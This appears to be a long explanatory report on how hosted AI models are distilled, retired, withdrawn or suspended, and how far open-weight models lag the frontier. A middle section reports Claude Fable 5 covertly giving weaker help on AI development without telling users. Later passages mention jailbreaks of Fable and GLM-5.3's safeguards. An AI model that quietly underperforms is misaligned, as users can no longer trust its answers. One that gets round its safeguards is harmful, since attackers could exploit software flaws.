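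Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation slow the final training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. If both succeed, Chinese labs will have fewer strong models to publish. Small organisations elsewhere would also lose out, because several of these labs release weights that anyone can download.

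### Bans that also protect incumbents

A developer that sells a general-purpose model can regard almost any new model as a competitor, so its ban on using outputs to train competing models restricts start-ups as well as stopping industrial copying. A start-up can't openly train on the outputs of the best available model, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each distil their own flagships into cheap models that compete with the start-up's. The same rule therefore restricts companies without a flagship far more.

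OpenAI's terms were affecting research by 2023. That year, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, from 52,000 examples that cost them less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. Alpaca copied some of that model's behaviour, but the researchers restricted it to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred the development of competing models, so a company couldn't safely build a product on it.

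Critics also find the developers' position inconsistent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books, and that US developers defend their own data collection as fair use. This is a reasonable complaint about who gets to set the rules, but it doesn't excuse using false identities or sending customers' private messages to another company.

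The developers' best reply is that they have to recover billions of dollars through fees, while a rival that trains on their models' answers can charge less because it skipped much of the research. This argument is stronger the more ability copying transfers. It is weaker, and developers need less protection, if, as NSTM-4 says, the copies fall short of the original and have to be renewed with every generation.

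Developers could protect most of their investment with narrower terms. They could bar large-scale use of outputs to train general-purpose models, but allow published research and small models that customers keep for their own work. OpenAI's business terms have made a limited exception for in-house models that classify or organise a customer's data. Developers could also lift the ban on a model's outputs once they retire it, when copying would no longer cost them much revenue.

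Until then, the accountancy firm should get written permission before it trains its lease-reading model on Opus's outputs, or use an open-weight model whose licence allows distillation. R1 qualifies because DeepSeek lets anyone train models on its outputs.

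## Changing or withdrawing access

The accountancy firm rents the model that reads its leases, so it depends on the developer to keep that model running and behaving as it did when the firm tested it. Shevlane counts the developer's control as an advantage of hosting, because the developer can correct or recall a faulty model for every customer at once. But customers can lose a working model just as quickly, for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

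A developer may change a model without telling anyone, retire it on a schedule, stop supplying a particular company, or suspend a model because a government orders it to. In 2026, customers got between zero and six months' warning.

### Changes that customers can't see

API customers choose a model by name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one fixed version, or *snapshot*. A name without a date, such as gpt-4o, may be an *alias*, which the model's developer can switch to a newer snapshot. A customer who uses an alias may get different answers without changing its own software.

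Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently, because the developer also controls everything around the weights. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the model's *system card*, a safety document, that Fable would give weaker help with frontier language-model development, such as building infrastructure for large training runs, without telling the user. The methods Anthropic might use included rewriting the prompt, adding small trained changes to the weights, and using *steering vectors*, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. Requests about cybersecurity or biology instead went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user could see the switch.

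Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, complained that Anthropic had "rug pulled" his access to cutting-edge models, as quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he explains that he objected to the hidden safeguard because he could no longer trust the model in his own field. A poor answer might be the best Fable could do, or it might be deliberately worse. He doesn't claim there that Anthropic had cancelled his access or that he had caught Fable giving him a weakened answer.

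Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that share were the same for every customer, it would affect about two of the accountancy firm's 6,000 monthly requests. But the safeguard targeted people who build language models, so someone like Lambert could have run into it far more often.

Anthropic imposed the restriction to avoid helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, but users flagged by mistake can't tell that it has happened. A researcher could publish a measurement of Fable's ability that actually measured the safeguard, much as customers of shadow APIs may have published results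 from the wrong model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, also objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging other people's.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and its API would give a reason for each refusal (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Still, Anthropic could correct its mistake for every user within days because it hosted the model.

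Fable's users knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Customers can look for undisclosed changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions, but a small set will detect only large changes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on 100 questions, the drop is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. On 400 questions, the same drop is about two standard errors and harder to attribute to chance. The questions also have to resemble the customer's work, since a test made up of leases would not have triggered Fable's safeguard, however many it included.

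### Retirement on a schedule

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the original GPT-4o and several reasoning models on 23 October 2026, according to an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026). OpenAI said the shutdowns would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Fine-tuned versions would end on the same day. According to a list that one forum user compiled, some had already outlived their base models by two years because OpenAI had let fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 keep running.

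One customer on the thread wrote that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting their fine-tuned models. Another said they would rather switch to Mistral, a Chinese model or an open one than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

OpenAI had to correct its email notice, which listed a model that wasn't being shut down. The notice gave the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so customers had to guess whether both would stop working. It also listed a model that, according to the same forum user, OpenAI had already shut down in March.

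GPT-5, o3 and several related models follow on 11 December, also after six months' notice. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small version of each on 14 January 2027. That gives customers three months' notice, half the minimum OpenAI promises for generally available models, and it lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. These four were the only surviving models that the forum user marked as open to fine-tuning in July. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but its fine-tuning service is closing, so customers can't train Luna there to do what their custom versions did.

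Models also stay available for less time than they used to. Each of OpenAI's main snapshots has a date in its name, so its lifespan can be calculated from that date to its actual or scheduled shutdown.

| Snapshot | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |
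| GPT-5, August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |

The trend isn't perfectly consistent, since an early snapshot of GPT-3.5 lasted only 18 months. But an academic who starts a study on a new model today should expect the model to be withdrawn within about 18 months, perhaps before the paper is published and others can repeat the experiment.

Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity, which must be arranged through its sales team. For most small customers, the realistic option is to test the recommended replacement and switch before the deadline.

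### Cut off because of a new owner

Cursor, a popular code editor, lets programmers use AI models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide any new ones in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, which came to 76 days.

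These are serious reasons if OpenAI described the violations accurately. But SpaceX competes with OpenAI through its Grok models, and Musk had spent the year fighting OpenAI in court, so an outsider can't easily separate concern about compliance from rivalry in a dispute that Cursor's users had no part in.

Cursor users could have switched to another company's model within Cursor, or kept using OpenAI's by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. They needed to do neither, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra.

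OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how people use its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. Developers spent 96 days unsure whether they would keep the models, the last 20 without a deadline to plan around.

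Windsurf, another code editor, got far less warning. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3 models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf bought some capacity from other hosts and let users supply their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

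### Suspended by government order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

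CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. In its statement, Anthropic said only that it had to act this broadly to ensure compliance. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's statement doesn't include that reason, but it is plausible, because an API key identifies an account, not the user's citizenship, and blocking foreign countries wouldn't exclude a French citizen in Texas.

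The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before it supplies a technology abroad. US law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Mondaq's *Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the department's action the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

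The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. The broader fear was that hackers could use these models to find flaws in software, a danger Anthropic had warned about when it introduced Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming everyone but conceded "some truth" to the warning.

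Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can currently rule out every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to others would stop nearly all new releases. O'Brien reports that Stanford security expert Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models.

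Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, and a technique that proved harmless in a demonstration might still find something worse. But if competing models could do the same work, removing Fable would have done little to stop an attacker. The letter gave no details, so Anthropic also had to work out what would satisfy the government.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable stayed offline, although Anthropic had designed it as the safer version for the public. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, since they could approve a short list of organisations but not millions of users.

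Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June that the two models no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

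Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, throughout the suspension. Fable had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

### A procedure for customers

No single precaution covers all four kinds of change, but a small organisation can prepare for most of them in five steps.

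1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated snapshot if there is one, and record the model's name, the date and the settings with important results. Some models don't offer this. The forum user's July list gives dates for GPT-5.5 but only undated names for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's API can also report a model's shutdown date, so a short program could check it every day and warn the firm.
2. **Keep test sets, prompts and training data in your own files.** OpenAI's hosted tools for testing models and storing prompts had their own shutdown date, 30 November 2026. A customer who kept its only copies there could have lost them just when it needed to test a replacement.
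3. **Qualify a second model from another company.** Run the same requests through both and compare the answers, speed and cost. Then send the second model a little real work each month, because a new account may have a low spending limit. The firm's 6,000 monthly tasks would cost $1,800 at 30 cents each. On the OpenAI spending tiers described earlier, it would need to have paid $250 already before it could spend that much in a month.
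4. **Hold an open-weight fallback.** Download the weights and licence, and check that the model runs on a rented server. It may do the job less well, but no developer can withdraw the copy.
5. **Agree on notice in the contract.** Ask for a minimum notice period, an explanation of any withdrawal, and continued service for a time if either company changes hands. A small customer probably can't negotiate OpenAI's standard terms, but it can compare what different providers promise. These clauses won't help much against a government order, which the developer has to obey.

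People who use AI through someone else's product can't do most of this themselves, but they can ask whether the product supports several models and lets them use their own API keys, the two features that protected Cursor's users.

### What an unprepared switch costs

The cost of switching depends on the work involved and on whether the customer finishes before the old model disappears:

cost = S + d × max(0, T − n)

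Here S is the cost of the work, T is the number of days it takes, n is the number of days' notice, and d is the daily cost of having no model.

Suppose the accountancy firm has no test set. It spends 50 hours preparing 200 leases with correct answers, 30 hours adapting its prompts and software, and 10 hours examining mistakes. At $30 an hour, these 90 hours cost $2,700, and three rounds of testing add $180 in model fees, so S is $2,880. If the firm can spare 30 hours a week, T is 21 days. Without a model, it reads its 30 most urgent leases by hand each day. At 10 minutes each, this takes five hours, so d is $150.

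The table applies these numbers to the notice periods in the real cases, as if the firm had depended on each service.

| Event | Notice | Days without a model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's retirement | 92 days | 0 | $2,880 |
| Cursor's cut-off, as first planned | 76 days | 0 | $2,880 |
| Windsurf's cut-off | About 5 days | 16 | $5,280 |
| Fable 5's suspension | None | 19 | $5,730 |

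The firm would lose only 19 days in the last case because Fable returned before the firm finished switching. The firm couldn't have known this in advance, so the table is based on a completed switch. The total also leaves out the other 170 leases that arrive each day and have to wait.

If the firm had already qualified a second model, it might switch in one day. Rerunning the 200 tests every three months would cost $60 in fees and perhaps an hour of staff time, or $360 a year. In a case like Fable's, that would save 18 days and $2,700, so the upkeep pays for itself if the chance of suddenly losing access is above about 13% a year. A firm whose leases can wait might reasonably take the risk. A hospital that would lose $10,000 a day should keep a second model ready even if the chance is only 0.2% a year.

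The test set is worth having in either case. Building it takes more than half the staff time in this example, and the firm can reuse it every time a provider retires a model.

### What a developer owes its customers

A developer can't promise to run every model forever, because old models occupy chips that newer ones could use and may have weaker safeguards. The developer can limit the harm from withdrawing a model by following its own notice periods and listing exactly which snapshots, aliases and custom versions will stop working. If it needs to act sooner for safety reasons, it should explain why as soon as it can do so without helping attackers.

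A withdrawal should also be no wider than the problem. If one ability is dangerous, the developer can visibly send requests for it to a weaker model, as Anthropic eventually did with Fable, and leave the rest of the service unchanged. If the developer no longer trusts a product company, it can stop supplying that company but let the product's users connect with their own accounts.

Customers with fine-tuned models need more time than other customers to switch models, because they can't take their model elsewhere and may have to rebuild it on a different base model. The developer should let them export their training data and test results, and keep the old version running until they have compared it with a replacement.

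Researchers need less capacity, but they need it for much longer. In the earlier example, the 15 chips for a trillion-parameter model cost $450,000, or $150,000 a year over three years. A developer with billions in revenue could afford to keep one slow copy of each important model for people who want to check published results. It would also need staff to maintain the copies and keep their safeguards current, so it might reasonably limit access to approved researchers.

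Governments have similar duties when they order a suspension. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." A law could still allow emergency orders while requiring officials to give the developer written reasons within a few days, state what would end the suspension, and let the order expire unless they renew it.

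## Judging whether capability has spread

Five questions help to judge whether a capability has spread to someone:

1. Can the actor use the capability, at a price and speed that suit the work?
2. Can it adapt the capability to its own purposes?
3. Can it study the capability, well enough for others to check what it finds?
4. Can it reproduce the capability without the provider's help?
5. Can it keep the capability if the provider objects?

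Each answer needs a named actor, a particular ability and a date so that someone could test it. For example, "In December 2026, a two-person firm can extract payment dates from leases with 95% accuracy" is specific enough to test, unlike "Small firms now have frontier AI."

A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it permanently but can't train another like it. A company that has distilled one skill from a hosted model can reproduce that skill even after the provider closes its account.

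### Three actors and one hosted flagship

The table applies the questions to a closed flagship model that customers reach through an API.

| Question | University group | Small firm in a poorer country | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, within its credits and rate limits | Yes, if the provider serves its country and it can afford the price | Yes, unless the provider bars it |
| Adapt | Prompts and retrieval; fine-tuning only for some smaller models | The same, if it has the staff | The same, though it has models of its own to adapt |
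| Study | Outputs, but not internals | Results on its own work | Outputs, but not internals |
| Reproduce | At most a narrow skill, where the terms allow it | At most a narrow skill, where the terms allow it | Partly, through its own research or through distillation, which the terms usually forbid |
| Keep | No | No | Only what it has built into its own models |

A university group that studies bias in hiring advice can send the flagship model 50,000 invented job applications and publish the results, but it can't look inside the model to see where the bias comes from. With an open-weight model, the group can study its internals, adapt it and keep a copy, provided it can find the hardware. The group will often want both, using the flagship to see how the newest models behave and the open one to find out why. However, an explanation found in the open model may not apply to the flagship.

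A four-person bookkeeping business in Nairobi needs almost nothing from a model beyond being able to use it. The business has no reason to read activations. It cares about keeping the model only to keep its own service running, and a different model might do that just as well.

The rival developer is in the opposite position. It already has plenty of AI to use and would gain most from reproducing the model, which the provider tries hardest to prevent. Hosting therefore lets people use a model they could never have trained, while withholding the means to reproduce it from the few who might manage it. This makes commercial sense, but it also makes the number of users very weak evidence on the last four questions.

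### What people mean by democratising AI

Companies often describe wide access as "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the term. Democratising *use* makes AI systems easier for many people to use. Democratising *development* lets more people help design, build and examine them. Democratising *profits* spreads the money made from AI, and democratising *governance* spreads influence over decisions about its use, development and profits.

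The five questions cover the first two meanings. "Use" corresponds to use, while "adapt", "study" and "reproduce" are parts of development. "Keep" is closer to governance, because it concerns what happens when someone else makes a decision the actor dislikes. But being protected from a decision doesn't give the actor a share in making it. The university group, for example, could hold a perfect copy of an old model and still have no influence over the next one.

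The test's five questions don't cover profits. Someone who builds a popular app on a hosted model earns money from it, and the model's developer earns money from every request. Seger and colleagues discuss taxes and the *Windfall Clause*, a proposed commitment by AI firms to donate part of their profits if these reached roughly 1% of world output. Neither would change any customer's answers to the five questions.

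The test also misses people who benefit from a capability without using it themselves. A tool that helps chemists find new drugs could also help someone find new poisons, and only a small number of researchers need it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few designated users could run such a tool under controls and share the medicines widely. Nearly everyone would then benefit from the tool despite failing all five questions.

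The limits a developer intended to place on access may not show how far a capability has spread. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and others it chose case by case, but a week later the weights had leaked and outsiders could keep copies. Google researchers withheld the code for an image-generation technique because of possible misuse, but one person reproduced the technique in 11 days.

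Seger and colleagues think governance takes priority over the other three meanings, because making a technology available to everyone isn't democratic if the people it affects would choose to restrict it. They would prefer companies to say "broad accessibility" when that is all the companies mean. They also describe ways to find out what people want, including citizens' assemblies whose members represent the population.

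This is persuasive but leaves open whose assembly should decide. An elected government ordered the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, which applied specifically to people who can't vote in American elections. Even if a national process is democratic at home, it can look like dependence to people in Nairobi.

### Measuring the gain against the next best option

Hosted access is worth only as much as it adds to what the actor could have had anyway:

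gain = (value − cost) with the hosted model − (value − cost) with the best alternative.

The alternative to a hosted frontier model might be an open-weight model, an older closed one, a search engine, a colleague or doing the work by hand. People who praise hosted access tend to compare it with having none of these, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

The accountancy firm's leases show how much the comparison matters. Suppose the firm saves ten minutes of work, worth $5, each time a model reads a lease correctly. The hosted flagship costs 30 cents per lease and reads 95% of them correctly, while an open-weight model on a rented server costs 10 cents per lease and reads 90% correctly.

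| Compared with | Net value of the flagship per lease | Net value of the alternative | Gain per lease | Gain on 6,000 leases a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | $4.45 | $0 | $4.45 | $26,700 |
| The open-weight model | $4.45 | $4.40 | $0.05 | $300 |

If mistakes cost nothing beyond the lost saving, a competent model provides almost all the benefit of the flagship. The five-point gap in accuracy matters much more if each wrong date also costs the firm $50 in penalties and apologies. The flagship's net value then falls to $1.95 a lease, and the open-weight model's falls to minus 60 cents. The firm would be better off reading by hand than using the open-weight model, and using the flagship would save it $11,700 a month compared with reading by hand.

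Open models are now a good alternative to closed ones for many tasks. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but the change they describe matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a closed model.

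The calculation measures what one firm would lose if it alone lost hosted access. If hosted models had never existed, the open-weight alternative might be worse too, since some open models were probably distilled from closed ones. Hosted models can therefore provide a large collective benefit even when a single customer gains little from access.

### How far behind the open alternative is

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag.

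"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The strict and generous rules give different lags for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Kimi scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release the previous November, so it was at least five months behind when it came out under the strict rule. The lag is shorter under the generous rule, because Kimi's score was close enough to those of some models newer than Gemini 3 Pro to count as matching them.

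The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. And closed developers sometimes have better models that they haven't released.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, looked only at cyber abilities. It estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month range reflects two kinds of test.

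The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

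AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The networks also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

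The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. One full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did less well on the network, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks in five domains. That comparison was between American and Chinese models, and DeepSeek's wasn't necessarily the best open model at the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index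 six to seven months earlier.

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is also the lowest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

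| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
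| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | About 3 months |

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. If every new open leader arrived 64 days behind and kept its lead among open models for 60 days, the average lag would be 94 days, about 50% longer than at launch.

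The capability gap between two models is easier to interpret in months than in index points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the index that Raschka used. On a different index from the same company, Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude, a gap of 28%. Neither percentage measures how much worse Kimi would be at a specific task, such as reading leases.

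### Why a few months can matter

A four-month lag can be most of the time available for defending computer systems. Like Pilz and colleagues, AISI values the lag as time to prepare.

Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders a head start from April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this head start was over by late September. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent evidence also suggests that the model is a capable attacker. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

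A short lag can also decide who wins when people or firms compete directly. Pilz and colleagues point to trading and litigation, where the reward goes to whoever does slightly better than the opponent. A small law firm may be far more capable than it was two years ago and still lose to a firm whose model is a few months newer.

The lag also depends on where the actor can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for an ordinary office computer, so most small organisations would have to rent it from a host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An actor that wants to run a model on its own computer, the safest answer to the fifth question, should therefore expect to be several months further behind than one that rents.

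### Who uses hosted models

The published figures on use come mostly from companies that sell AI, and each company can see only its own corner of the market.

Anthropic's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* (2025), part of its Economic Index, divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means a country's use per working-age person matches the world average. Israel scored 7 and Singapore about 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% more income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person. By that relationship, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use per person.

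Anthropic's data covers only Claude, so it can't show who uses AI overall. Anthropic doesn't serve China or Russia, Claude appeals especially to programmers, and someone in Lagos who uses ChatGPT instead doesn't appear in the data. Anthropic's next report, in January 2026, found no clear sign that low-use countries were catching up.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* covers more products. It estimated that 16.3% of people in the world used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Among working-age people, the share rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the richer countries it groups as the Global North, and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft described this as a widening divide. The gap grew in percentage points, but use grew at almost the same rate in both groups, and the North's share was about 1.75 times the South's in both periods.

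Microsoft based its estimates on activity on devices that run its software, then adjusted for other devices and for internet access. The estimates are likely to be weakest where people mainly use cheap Android phones, because the adjustments matter most there. A person who asked one question in six months also counts the same as one who works with AI all day.

When OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), it said that by May 2025 the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is a more hopeful sign, but fast growth is easier from a low starting point and can still leave a large gap.

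These figures mostly describe people using chat apps. The best public source on developers is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through the model router OpenRouter. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% over the study period, while Africa accounted for less than 1%. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens.

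OpenRouter assigns traffic to the country where the customer pays its bill. If a company in California runs a farming adviser for 100,000 people in Kenya, every question counts as American traffic. The data excludes large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and anyone who runs a downloaded model. The small amount of African traffic probably reflects a real shortage of African AI developers, but it doesn't measure how many Africans benefit from products that others built.

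Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 17% of EU businesses with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized businesses and 55% of large ones. The survey counts every kind of AI, including systems that companies run themselves, and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

All these sources provide data on the first of the five questions. None counts how many customers could adapt a model, or how many would still have a comparable model a month after losing their provider.

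### What changed for people who got access

People can use a model without benefiting from it, so the better evidence comes from experiments that compare people given access with similar people without it.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit.

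The average combined two opposite results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those doing badly lost 8% to 10%. An early analysis suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A later version put more weight on which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. Both explanations are tentative, but under either one, the same model at the same price can widen a gap between its users.

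A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better average result. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied first-year senior secondary pupils who attended six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Every ability group benefited, but girls and pupils with higher starting marks gained most.

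The comparison pupils had no extra sessions, so the result combines the effects of the model, the teachers' guidance, the computers and the additional hours of English. It is good evidence for the whole programme, but it can't show how much the pupils would have learned if a teacher had run the same sessions with a textbook.

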